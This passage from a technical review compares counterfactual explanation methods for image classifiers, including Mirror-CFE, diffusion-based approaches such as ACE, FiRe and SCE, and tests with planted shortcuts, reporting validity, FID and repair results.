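The classification loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the class probabilities at a point and the classifier's probabilities for the decoded image. If the point implies a 60% probability of the target class, the loss also penalizes an image that gets 95%. This is stricter than the usual cross-entropy, which only rewards the target label. The adversarial loss comes from a discriminator and favours realistic images.

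The reconstruction loss, $|x-G(F(x))|$, compares a real image with its decoded version. Most points on the path have no correct image to compare with, so the feature reconstruction loss, $\lVert z_k-F(G(z_k))\rVert$, compares each point with the features the classifier extracts from its decoded image.

When Chowdhury and colleagues tried adding a proximity loss, which penalizes the pixel difference between the query and the counterfactual, the decoder learned to produce adversarial examples. The classification and feature losses depend on the image only through the classifier, so a faint pattern that produces the right features satisfies both, and the proximity loss favors it over larger changes. The discriminator probably does little to prevent this, since the picture still looks like a real image of the source class.

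They replaced the proximity loss with a triangulation loss, named after the way one can locate an aircraft from its distances to known satellites. For a query $x$, a decoded image $x_k$ and a real image $x_t$ of the target class with features $z_t$, it asks that

$$\frac{|x_k-x_t|}{|x-x_k|}\approx\frac{\lVert z_k-z_t\rVert}{\lVert z-z_k\rVert}=\beta$$

The loss is zero if $|x-x_k|$ is within 20% of $|x_k-x_t|/\beta$. Suppose the target image in the earlier example has features $(-1.8,\,1.6)$. The mirror image is 4 away from these features and 8 away from the query, so $\beta=0.5$, and the decoded image should differ twice as much from the query as from the target image. An adversarial example might differ by 0.01 from the query and 0.20 from the target image. The first difference would need to be between 0.32 and 0.48 to avoid a penalty, so the penalty is 0.31. An image with differences of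 0.14 and 0.07 would incur no penalty. Before the path reaches the plane, the loss uses images of the source class instead.

The triangulation loss may matter less than the paper's argument suggests. In a test on clothing images, removing it raised validity at the mirror image from 94.9% to 97.1% and slightly improved the FID. The only drop was in the share of images that kept the target label after blurring, from 96.0% to 92.1%. Most of the method's benefit may come from leaving out the proximity loss, but the paper gives no figures for a decoder trained with that loss.

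### Details copied from the query

A decoder given only the final features produces adequate 28 by 28 pixel images, but its larger images are blurry. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) shows that image generation depends heavily on the form of the features. The researchers trained an add-on that makes a pre-trained diffusion model generate images from a classifier's features. With the full 7 by 7 grid of features from a ResNet-50, the classifier gave the generated image the same label as the original in 63% of cases, compared with 22% when the generator received only the average over the grid. The classifier computes its label from this same average, so the average contained the information needed for the label, but the generator usually could not turn it into a suitable image.

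Mirror-CFE uses the average for its geometry but also passes grids from several layers to the decoder through skip connections, as in a U-Net. These grids carry the query's fine detail, including the parts that should change, so the decoder could copy the query and ignore the edited features. To prevent this, a small network edits the features passed through the skip connections based on the changed final features. A mask confines these edits to regions where a class activation map shows strong evidence for the source or target class. This map is a heat map computed from the last layer's weights. The mask grows as $k$ increases.

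The table shows what each part contributes for 224 by 224 pixel portraits, where the task is to open or close the mouth.

| Version | Validity | Pixel difference | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connections, no editing | 3% | 0.07 | 4.20 |
| Editing without the mask | 78% | 0.14 | 40.12 |
| Editing with the mask | 94% | 0.08 | 8.97 |

The version without editing scores best on proximity and realism because it hardly changes the query. Some of the full method's realism must also come from copying the query.

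The mirror geometry specifies only a shift in the average over the grid. Mirror-CFE adds that shift to every cell, but adding 49 times the shift to a single cell of a 7 by 7 grid would give the same average. The location of the visible change in the image therefore depends on the mask and the decoder, not on the mirror geometry.

The mask also limits the method to classifiers that average their final grid, which ResNets do but few transformers do. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar reflection in the latent space of a foundation model, a large general-purpose network. It first approximates the classifier with a linear one in that space, then crosses the approximate boundary by changing one component of the code at a time. The resulting picture explains the approximation, which may differ from the classifier.

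### Results on four datasets

Chowdhury and colleagues tested Mirror-CFE on three pairs of similar digits from MNIST, three pairs of garments from the small greyscale images in Fashion-MNIST, microscope images of two types of blood cell from Blood-MNIST, and open and closed mouths from CelebA-HQ. The classifiers were ResNets with accuracies of 99% on MNIST, 94% on Fashion-MNIST, 99% on Blood-MNIST and 84% on CelebA-HQ.

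C3LT, which moves the codes of an image generator, was the strongest of the five methods compared with Mirror-CFE. The table also gives two versions of Mirror-CFE: the first image on the path to receive the target label, and the mirror image at $k=1$. The blur test measures how many images keep the target label after blurring, which is meant to destroy adversarial patterns. FIDs are comparable only within a dataset.

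| Dataset | Method | Validity | Validity after blur | Pixel difference | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C3LT | 100% | 79% | 0.17 | 8.95 |
| | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 100% | 99% | 0.16 | 3.25 |
| | Mirror-CFE, mirror image | 100% | 99% | 0.26 | 3.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | C3LT | 100% | 87% | 0.32 | 11.55 |
| | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 99% | 99% | 0.12 | 2.80 |
| | Mirror-CFE, mirror image | 99% | 96% | 0.25 | 4.40 |
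| Blood-MNIST | C3LT | 99% | 99% | 0.16 | 96.03 |
| | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 99% | 99% | 0.05 | 86.02 |
| | Mirror-CFE, mirror image | 99% | 98% | 0.14 | 132.93 |
| CelebA-HQ | C3LT | 100% | 81% | 0.21 | 35.28 |
| | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 94% | 87% | 0.08 | 8.78 |
| | Mirror-CFE, mirror image | 94% | 89% | 0.08 | 8.97 |

The first flip changes the image less than C3LT does on every dataset and has a better FID. On the portraits, C3LT's generator has to redraw the whole face and sometimes alters the person's identity, while Mirror-CFE can copy most of the face through its skip connections. Mirror-CFE's lower validity there may be partly due to shorter training, since it made 30 passes through the data and C3LT made 200.

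Two of the other methods had some of the best scores for similarity and realism: REVISE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, and Dhurandhar and colleagues' pertinent-negative method. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that these methods produced adversarial examples, but an adversarial example has the target label, and only 2% to 19% of these images did. A simpler explanation is that many of them barely differed from real images of the source class.

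The blur test is a weak check, because even an adversarial attack can pass it. Projected gradient descent, one of the comparison methods, is such an attack, and 99% of its blood cell images had the target label both before and after blurring. Chowdhury and colleagues describe their first-flip example for blood cells and two of their three for clothing as adversarial, although 99% of first-flip images on both datasets passed the test. In the other clothing example, a T-shirt gains sleeves and becomes a pullover. On the digits, the first flip makes small, sensible edits, such as erasing part of a line to turn an 8 into a 3.

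Examples further along the path look more like the target class, so a user may have to look well beyond the boundary to see a meaningful change. Those examples also differ more from the query. For blood cells, continuing to the mirror image also makes the FID worse than C3LT's.

The animations can start from misclassified images, with the correct class as the target. In one example, the classifier had labelled a checked coat as a shirt, and the decoder removed the checks as the label changed to "coat". Many shirts in the collection are checked, so the classifier may have learned to associate the pattern with shirts. Adding checks to photographs of plain coats could test this, but the study does not do so.

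### How faithful the images are

Mirror-CFE's claim to faithfulness is based on using the classifier's own features and boundary without retraining the classifier. This claim is justified for the last layer, because the vector $w$ specifies exactly which features separate the two classes, and the step changes each feature in proportion to its weight in $w$. But the user sees a decoded image, and the decoder has learned from other images what usually goes with those features.

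A decoder can add information that is missing from the features it receives. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one to reconstruct colour photographs from features computed on grey versions. It often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly but sometimes chose the wrong colour. Similarly, if people with open mouths in the training portraits often wore lipstick, Mirror-CFE's decoder might add lipstick as it opened a mouth, even if the classifier ignored lipstick. The feature reconstruction loss would not prevent this, because a change that the classifier ignores does not alter its features.

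Chowdhury and colleagues measure faithfulness by comparing the decoded images with the points they came from. On the three smaller-image datasets, the classifier's confidence differed from the intended value by an average of 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. The average difference in features was 0.012 for digits, 0.013 for clothing and 0.085 for blood cells, but the paper does not give the length of the steps to compare these with. Training minimises much the same quantities, and an adversarial pattern could score well on both measures. Planting a known fault in the classifier would be a more independent test.

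Individual animations can also depart from the geometry. In one, which starts from a 4 misclassified as a "9", the classifier's confidence in "4" rises sharply when $k$ is nearly 0.8, whereas the formula puts the steepest change at 0.5.

Some points on the path may also have features that no real image has. In a ResNet, the final features are averages of numbers that cannot be negative, so the mirror image $(-1.8,\,-2.4)$ in the example could not come from any picture. With hundreds of features, each moves much less, but one that starts near zero can still end up negative. The decoder still produces a picture for such a point, and the picture may look convincing, since Dosovitskiy and Brox got somewhat realistic images even from random feature vectors.

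*FeatInv* offers some evidence that straight paths leave the region of real features. When Neukirch and colleagues mixed the feature grids of two photographs, the generated image usually matched the requested features worst when the mixture was equal. They conclude that averaging two grids is "in general not a well-defined operation", and recommend checking for features outside the classifier's normal range. Chowdhury and colleagues plot their mirror images among the features of real digits and clothes, and the mirror images fall inside the target class's cluster. However, the plot uses t-SNE, which distorts distances when it maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions.

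Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, measured the problem in the features. They searched for label changes within a fixed distance of each query and checked how far the end point was from real examples of the target class. Some searches crossed the boundary but ended where there were few examples of that class. In two examples with digits, they added a term that pulls the features towards their nearest neighbours in the target class, much like Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype term. For an 8 with "3" as the target, the original search failed to change the label and ended 11.32 from the target examples. With the added term, the search succeeded and ended 6.06 away. A similar term could bend Mirror-CFE's path towards real features, but the path would no longer be the shortest one across the boundary.

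Gemou and colleagues also retrained only the last layer several times, varying only its random starting weights. Accuracy stayed nearly the same, but the share of queries whose label the search could change varied much more. Mirror-CFE's mirror plane can therefore shift between two classifiers that perform almost equally well. A faithful explanation should shift with it, but a user who sees the animation for only one classifier could mistake an accident of training for a real difference between the classes.

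## Generative counterfactuals and how they compare

Mirror-CFE needs a new decoder for each classifier. Most current methods instead start from a generative model trained to produce images from one domain, such as faces or chest X-rays, and use the classifier to choose among the images it can produce. Their counterfactuals are usually the most realistic available. However, the generator has also learned which features tend to occur together in its training images, so the counterfactuals can include added features that don't affect the classifier's output.

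### Searching a generator's codes

Goldwasser and Hooker propose about the simplest such method. They encode the query as $z$ and repeat the step

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

until the classifier's output $f$ reaches a chosen value. Here $G$ is the generator and $\eta$ the step size. This is an ordinary adversarial attack, except that it changes the code instead of the pixels. As in Latent-CF, no distance term keeps the result near the query. They used a VAE with 64-number codes for handwritten digits. When the target was the correct class for a 6 that the classifier had labelled 0, the stroke at the top left grew longer.

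The face experiments used StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained for three days on four graphics cards. A GAN normally has no encoder, so a code that reproduced each portrait had to be found by search. For some portraits the search found no good code, and the reconstruction already had a different profile, eyes or hair before the counterfactual search began. A user who compares the counterfactual with the original photograph would wrongly attribute those differences to the classifier.

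Older GAN methods use the classifier when training the generator. Progressive exaggeration (2020), called EBPE in the GdVAE comparison, trains a GAN to generate a realistic image for any requested classifier output. StylEx, from *Explaining in Style*, trains a StyleGAN for a particular classifier, then changes its style values one at a time to see which affect the prediction. A generator trained this way is more likely to learn the details that affect the classifier's predictions, but each new classifier needs a new generator.

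*LeapFactual* uses a flow, a network that gives a velocity for every point in latent space and so carries one distribution of codes into another. Training pairs a random Gaussian point $z_0$ with the code $z_1$ of an image that the classifier assigns to class $c$. The network learns to predict the velocity $z_1-z_0$ from $c$, $t$ and the point $(1-t)z_0+tz_1$ on the line between them. To produce a counterfactual, *LeapFactual* follows the flow backwards under the source label, which removes the class information from the image's code, and then forwards under the target label, which adds the new class. Ideally, a slanted 8 in thick strokes becomes a 6 with the same slant and thickness.

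The flow needs only labels, so it can even explain human annotators' judgements. As with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototypes, though, two classifiers that give the same labels would get the same explanations. The method also aims for images that cross the true boundary between the classes, even where the classifier's boundary is elsewhere. Such images are useful as new training data, but an auditor may want to see exactly where the classifier's boundary is wrong.

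### TraCE and the classifier's uncertainty

A search can also go wrong because the classifier is too confident. Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022), in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, try to prevent this with TraCE, a method that shares its lead author with DISC. An autoencoder compresses a chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels into 100 numbers. One network predicts a value $\hat y$ from this code, such as the patient's age or a class score, and another predicts a margin $\delta$. They train the two so that the interval from $\hat y-\delta$ to $\hat y+\delta$ contains the true value about 90% of the time. For a query with code $z$ and a desired value $\bar y$, the search then looks for the code $z'$ that minimises

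$$\eta_1\lVert z'-z\rVert_2^2+\eta_2\,L+\eta_3\,\delta$$

$$L=\max(0,\,\hat y-\delta-\bar y+0.05)+\max(0,\,\bar y-\hat y-\delta+0.05)$$

Suppose the user asks for an age of 20 and the current prediction is 30, plus or minus 6. The interval starts at 24, so $L$ is 4.05. $L$ falls to zero once the interval contains 20 by a small margin. The last term is there to stop the search from achieving this with a very wide interval.

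With the weights used for the example images, $\eta_2=0.5$ and $\eta_3=0.2$, widening the margin by 1 lowers the second term by 0.5 and raises the third by only 0.2. Until the interval contains the target, the search can therefore lower the objective by moving to codes where the prediction is less certain, which the method should avoid.

TraCE reached the target class for 87% of 500 test images that the classifier labelled normal or abnormal, according to the results table (88% according to the text). A plain search in the same latent space reached it for 68%, and an ensemble of five networks for 80%. TraCE also altered fewer pixels than either. But each method had its own classifier, so some of the difference may come from the classifiers rather than the search. TraCE can explain only predictors that work on the autoencoder's codes, so someone with an existing classifier that takes pixels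 as input would have to replace it to use TraCE.

### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. One can produce a noisy version $x_t$ of an image $x_0$ in a single step:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in $x_t$. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise. To generate a counterfactual, one starts from a partly noised query, which preserves the pose and composition but lets the details change.

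The classifier comes in through Bayes' theorem, which splits the direction towards more probable images of class $y$ into two parts:

$$\nabla\log p(x_t|y)=\nabla\log p(x_t)+\nabla\log p(y|x_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first part and the classifier the second. Expressed as a correction to the noise estimate, this is classifier guidance, which Oueslati and colleagues give as

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y|x_t)$$

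For a single pixel, one step of a run could go as follows:

1. The pixel has a brightness of 0.5. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$ and a noise value of 1, its noisy version is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0.
2. The network correctly estimates the noise as 1. Without guidance, the implied clean value would be (1.0 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5, the original brightness.
3. The classifier's gradient at this pixel is 0.5, meaning that a brighter pixel would favour the target class. Guidance lowers the noise estimate to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the implied clean value rises to (1.0 − 0.42)/0.8 = 0.725.
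4. The model removes part of the estimated noise and repeats the calculation at the next lower noise level, until no noise remains.

The formula requires a classifier that works on noisy images, which ordinary classifiers do not. DiME (2022) therefore denoises the image completely at every step so that the classifier receives a clean input. According to Oueslati and colleagues, this takes about 1,800 denoising steps per counterfactual. FastDiME estimates the clean image in one step, which is faster but less accurate. DVCE needs only a single run and combines the classifier's gradient with that of an adversarially robust network.

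ACE (2023) uses the diffusion model as a filter in front of the classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues add a little noise to the image, remove it in five denoising steps and feed the result to the classifier. They then pass the gradient back through all five steps to update the image, and make 50 such updates. The filter removes fine adversarial speckles, so the search has to make larger, more meaningful changes. Finally, they keep the regions that differ most from the query, restore the original image everywhere else and use the diffusion model to blend the two.

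### What followed in 2025 and 2026

ACE spends most of its time on repeated denoising, and it doesn't determine which regions may change until the end. Newer methods address one or both of these problems. The table shows the results Zeng and colleagues report for adding or removing smiles in CelebA-HQ portraits of 256 by 256 pixels. The FID compares the counterfactuals with the original images. Because most pixels in a counterfactual come straight from its query, Jeanneret and colleagues introduced the split FID, which compares counterfactuals of one half of the images with the originals of the other half. The fifth column gives the average number of facial attributes that changed, as judged by a separate network.

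| Method | Generator | FID | Split FID | Attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE (2021) | VAE | 107.0 | not reported | 7.41 | not reported |
| STEEX (2022) | GAN | 21.9 | not reported | 5.27 | not reported |
| DiME (2022) | Diffusion | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 97.0% |
| ACE (2023) | Diffusion | 3.21 | 20.2 | 1.56 | 95.0% |
| MaskDiME (2026) | Diffusion | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 99.4% |
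| FiRe (2026) | One-step flow | 1.98 | 17.9 | 1.22 | 99.9% |

FiRe, which Zeng and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps the image at one noise level throughout, a mix of 60% query image and 40% noise. A generator called Pixel Mean Flow predicts the clean image from this mix in a single step. FiRe finds the small share of pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest (5% for smiles in the smaller CelebA portraits), changes the noisy image only there, and predicts the clean image again. The step size shrinks as the target probability approaches 85%, where the search stops. More than 99% of successful searches needed ten updates or fewer.

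From ACE to FiRe, the FID fell by 38% but the split FID by only 11%, so much of the apparent progress comes from leaving more of the query unchanged. Zeng and colleagues' tests of their method's components support this. Without masks or early stopping, the method had an FID of 19.1. Adding the masks, which copy the rest of the picture from the query, lowered it to 4.0. Local edits are still an advantage, because they leave the user fewer differences to interpret.

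*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) presents ECED, which also chooses the region first. A class activation map marks the part of the photograph that supports the source class, and the search sets the classifier's gradient to zero everywhere else. A small step along this pruned gradient still raises the target probability, unless the pruned gradient is zero. In tests with a ResNet-50 on pairs of similar ImageNet classes, using images of 512 by 512 pixels, ECED turned cheetahs into cougars or the reverse in 100% of cases, compared with 95% for the better version of ACE. For zebras and sorrel horses, the rates were 98.5% and 81%.

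The ECED paper objects that DVCE's robust helper network can obscure what the explained classifier contributes. The same concern applies to ECED, which gives its generator, Stable Diffusion, the name of the target class as a text prompt. Prompted with "Persian cat", Stable Diffusion will give an Egyptian cat longer fur whether or not the classifier relies on fur.

Oueslati and colleagues' method, C-VCE, lets the user choose the change by switching a named concept, such as "smiling" or "beard", on or off in a layer of the diffusion model. The diffusion model then generates the change, and the classifier's gradient only determines where it may appear. On CelebA, C-VCE changed the images 31% less than L-DVCE, a latent-space version of DVCE, but flipped the label slightly less often (97.9% compared with 99.8%). C-VCE is good for testing a hypothesis about the classifier but less suited to finding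 one, because the user has to name the feature in advance.

### Blond hair and lipstick

Suppose a classifier recognises blond people by hair colour alone, and the generator has learned a correlation between blond hair and lipstick from celebrity portraits. Let a generated face have blondness $h=z_1$ and lipstick $l=0.8z_1+0.6z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two numbers in its latent code. The classifier's output is $h$, so its gradient in latent space is $(1,0)$. Following the gradient until $h$ has risen by 1 also adds 0.8 units of lipstick.

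Making the hair blond without changing the lips would require lowering $z_2$ by 1.33. The step would then have length 1.67 instead of 1, so a search for the smallest change in latent space will add the lipstick. The user sees a blond woman with red lips and may wrongly conclude that the classifier uses both hair color and lipstick. Measures of validity, realism and closeness to the query would not reveal this mistake, because the counterfactual satisfies all three.

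Guided diffusion can produce the same error, because each step follows the sum of a term from the classifier and a term from the generator. The classifier's term makes the hair blond, and the generator's term then pushes the image toward whatever usually accompanies blond hair.

Restricting the edits to a region helps in some cases. ACE derives its mask from the differences between the original and edited images, so strong lipstick would fall inside the mask and remain in the counterfactual. FiRe derives its mask from the classifier's gradient, which should be close to zero at the mouth, so it would restore the original lips. But no mask can separate features that share pixels, such as make-up and complexion.

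This possibility makes some published findings hard to interpret. Goldwasser and Hooker measured which attributes changed in 100 counterfactuals for each of three face classifiers. Make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the top five for youth, attractiveness and femininity alike. They concluded that these features drive the classifiers' predictions. They may well be right, but their StyleGAN3 learned from the same celebrity portraits and could have added the three together even if a classifier responded to only one of them. A similar doubt applies to Thiagarajan and colleagues' finding that signs of age in an X-ray raise the predicted probability of disease.

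Separate counterfactuals for the same query are better evidence. Bender and colleagues designed the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) to find several. For a classifier of blond hair, one counterfactual changed the hair colour, and another changed the label by altering male and female features, for example by adding a beard. If the hair stayed blond in the second image, a change of hair colour cannot explain the new label, so the classifier must respond to the gender features or to something that changed with them.

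DiDAE, the method of *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, pursues this separation by changing one component of the code at a time. For a component with direction $v_k$ and a linear approximation to the classifier with weights $w$, the shift that reverses the output is

$$-\frac{2\,w\cdot z}{w\cdot v_k}\,v_k$$

With weights of 4 for hair colour and 0.5 for lipstick and a code of $(1,1)$, the output is 4.5. Changing the hair alone requires a shift of 2.25, while changing the lipstick alone requires 18, which would probably not yield a face. The much larger shift for lipstick shows how little the approximate classifier relies on it.

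A generator can also fail to produce a feature the classifier uses. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces, C-VCE changed the label in only 1.3% of cases, because the combination rarely occurs in CelebA. L-DVCE changed it in 74.8% of cases, but with visible artefacts. Oueslati and colleagues consider C-VCE's result an advantage because it respects the data, but it doesn't show how a classifier treats bearded women.

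### Tests with a planted shortcut

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested TraCE by writing the word "PNEUMONIA" in the top left corner of every abnormal X-ray and retraining both the autoencoder and the classifier on the modified dataset. In their examples, TraCE changed the classifier's prediction from normal to abnormal by adding the word, and from abnormal to normal by erasing it. They did not count how often this happened. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary X-rays probably could not have generated the word.

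Bender and colleagues ran much larger tests. Besides the portraits with a copyright tag, they used an artificial dataset in which the correct class depends on the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness usually matches the square's. They also used microscope images of tissue in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

A simulated user then tries to repair each classifier. Suppose a counterfactual changes the prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling" by removing the tag, without changing the mouth. The simulated user, who knows the right answer, sees that the person is still smiling and adds the picture to the training data with the label "smiling". After retraining, the classifier should rely less on the tag. The table shows the share of the classifier's errors that this procedure removed, measured on images without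 the misleading correlation.

| Classifier and shortcut | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, copyright tag (ResNet-18) | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Smile, copyright tag (vision transformer) | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 30.9% |
| Small square, background brightness | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Malignant tissue, hospital | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

FastDiME was hardly more useful than DiME for repairing the smile classifiers. ACE did better on these but failed on the squares dataset, where it changed the label in only 3.4% of cases. The shortcut there covers most of the image, and ACE's distance term and final restoration both limit such large changes.

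SCE differs from ACE in three main ways. It follows the gradient of a second model, trained to imitate the classifier but respond more smoothly, and stops when the original classifier's label changes. It restores the unchanged regions after every step instead of once at the end. It also blocks the changes made by earlier counterfactuals, so the next one must change something else. On the squares, smoothing mattered most. Without it, the search changed the label in only 2% of cases.

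The advantage is smaller when the shortcut is a natural feature. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* repeats the repair test with a blond-hair classifier whose training data linked hair colour to gender in 98% of cases. SCE removed 23.4% of the errors, DiDAE 20.4%, ACE 19.9% and DiME 18.3%. SCE's lead over ACE was only 3.5 percentage points, even though 92% of SCE's attempts changed the label given by both the classifier and an imitation of it, compared with 26.5% of ACE's.

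### Leaving the classifier out

He and Gori's method searches for counterfactuals without using the classifier. In their August 2026 paper, they object to the classifier's biases and misplaced confidence, and argue that classifier-guided methods give little insight into which features caused the label to change.

One method encodes each image with StyleGAN2 and splits the code into a common part $c$ and a part $s$ specific to one group. A discriminator is trained to distinguish the two groups from $c$ alone, and another network is trained to predict $s$ from $c$. The split is trained to make both networks fail, which pushes everything specific to a group into $s$. To add a tumour to a healthy brain scan, the method combines the scan's $c$ with the $s$ of a scan that shows a tumour.

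For adding tumours, the FID was 27.5, compared with 32.4 for FastDiME and 38.6 for ACE. A classifier gave 95.3% of the images the intended label, slightly fewer than the 97.7% for ACE. ACE changed the pixels about a seventh as much, but some of the tumours that the diffusion methods added were small or in the wrong place.

Classifier-free counterfactuals cannot reveal a classifier's shortcuts on their own, but they could complement classifier-guided ones. If a classifier-guided counterfactual changes the edge of a scan and a classifier-free one changes only the tissue, the edge would be a good place to look for a shortcut.

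### What the methods require

All these methods need a generator that covers the domain. One can often download a suitable model for faces and everyday photographs, but someone has to train one for an unusual kind of medical scan, which requires many images but usually no labels. C-VCE also needs a label for every concept in every training image. Zeng and colleagues trained their generators for 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four graphics cards. Van Looveren and Klaise's small encoder takes far less training and DISC's drawing network takes none, although DISC's best version needs labelled data.

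The times in the table come from different computers and image sizes, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | What it needs from the classifier | Time per image | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Gradients | 294 s | Brain scans, 256 × 256 |
| ACE | Gradients | 21 s | Brain scans, 256 × 256 |
| ACE | Gradients | 184 s | Reported in the ECED paper |
| DVCE | Gradients, plus a robust second classifier | 52 s | Reported in the ECED paper |
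| ECED | Gradients and activations | 150 s | Photographs, 512 × 512 |
| SCE | Gradients, plus a trained imitation | about 50 s | CelebA faces |
| FiRe | Gradients | 0.4 s | CelebA faces, 128 × 128 |
| DiDAE | Outputs only | 0.08 s | CelebA faces |
| He and Gori | Nothing | 0.25 s | Brain scans, 256 × 256 |

Speed is no longer a good reason to avoid generators. FiRe takes less time for a portrait than the full prototype search took for a 28 by 28 pixel digit, though on much stronger hardware. FiRe also handled chest X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels, where it removed pacemakers and changed the label every time. Van Looveren and Klaise's experiments stopped at small digits and DISC's at 96 by 96 pixels. The methods still differ in how much access to the classifier they need. DiDAE, *LeapFactual* and the prototype search (without its prediction loss) can explain a black box, while DISC and most diffusion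 methods need gradients.

### Comparisons that are missing

Some direct comparisons with generators exist. DISC has been compared with a GAN in its own paper and with ACE on deepfakes. The GdVAE has been compared with five other methods, Kelly and colleagues' method with a GAN and a diffusion model on medical images, and the prototype search with GAN-based methods on digits.

The main comparisons behind the newer diffusion results include neither the prototype search nor DISC. Jeanneret and colleagues mention both as earlier work but compare ACE with other generative methods. Bender and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Oueslati and colleagues also compare their methods only with generative ones. These results therefore don't show how much realism a user would give up by choosing the prototype search or DISC over a diffusion method for the same faces and classifier.

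The gap matters most for planted shortcuts. The FakeMNIST test of the prototype search comes closest to filling it, but that test included neither DISC nor a diffusion model. One result from Bender and colleagues' squares suggests that the comparison could be worthwhile. When they stopped filtering SCE's gradient through the diffusion model and used the model only to restore unchanged regions, the share of errors removed fell from 93.4% to 32.8%. That was still more than three times the share removed by ACE, DiME or FastDiME, which made full use of their generators.
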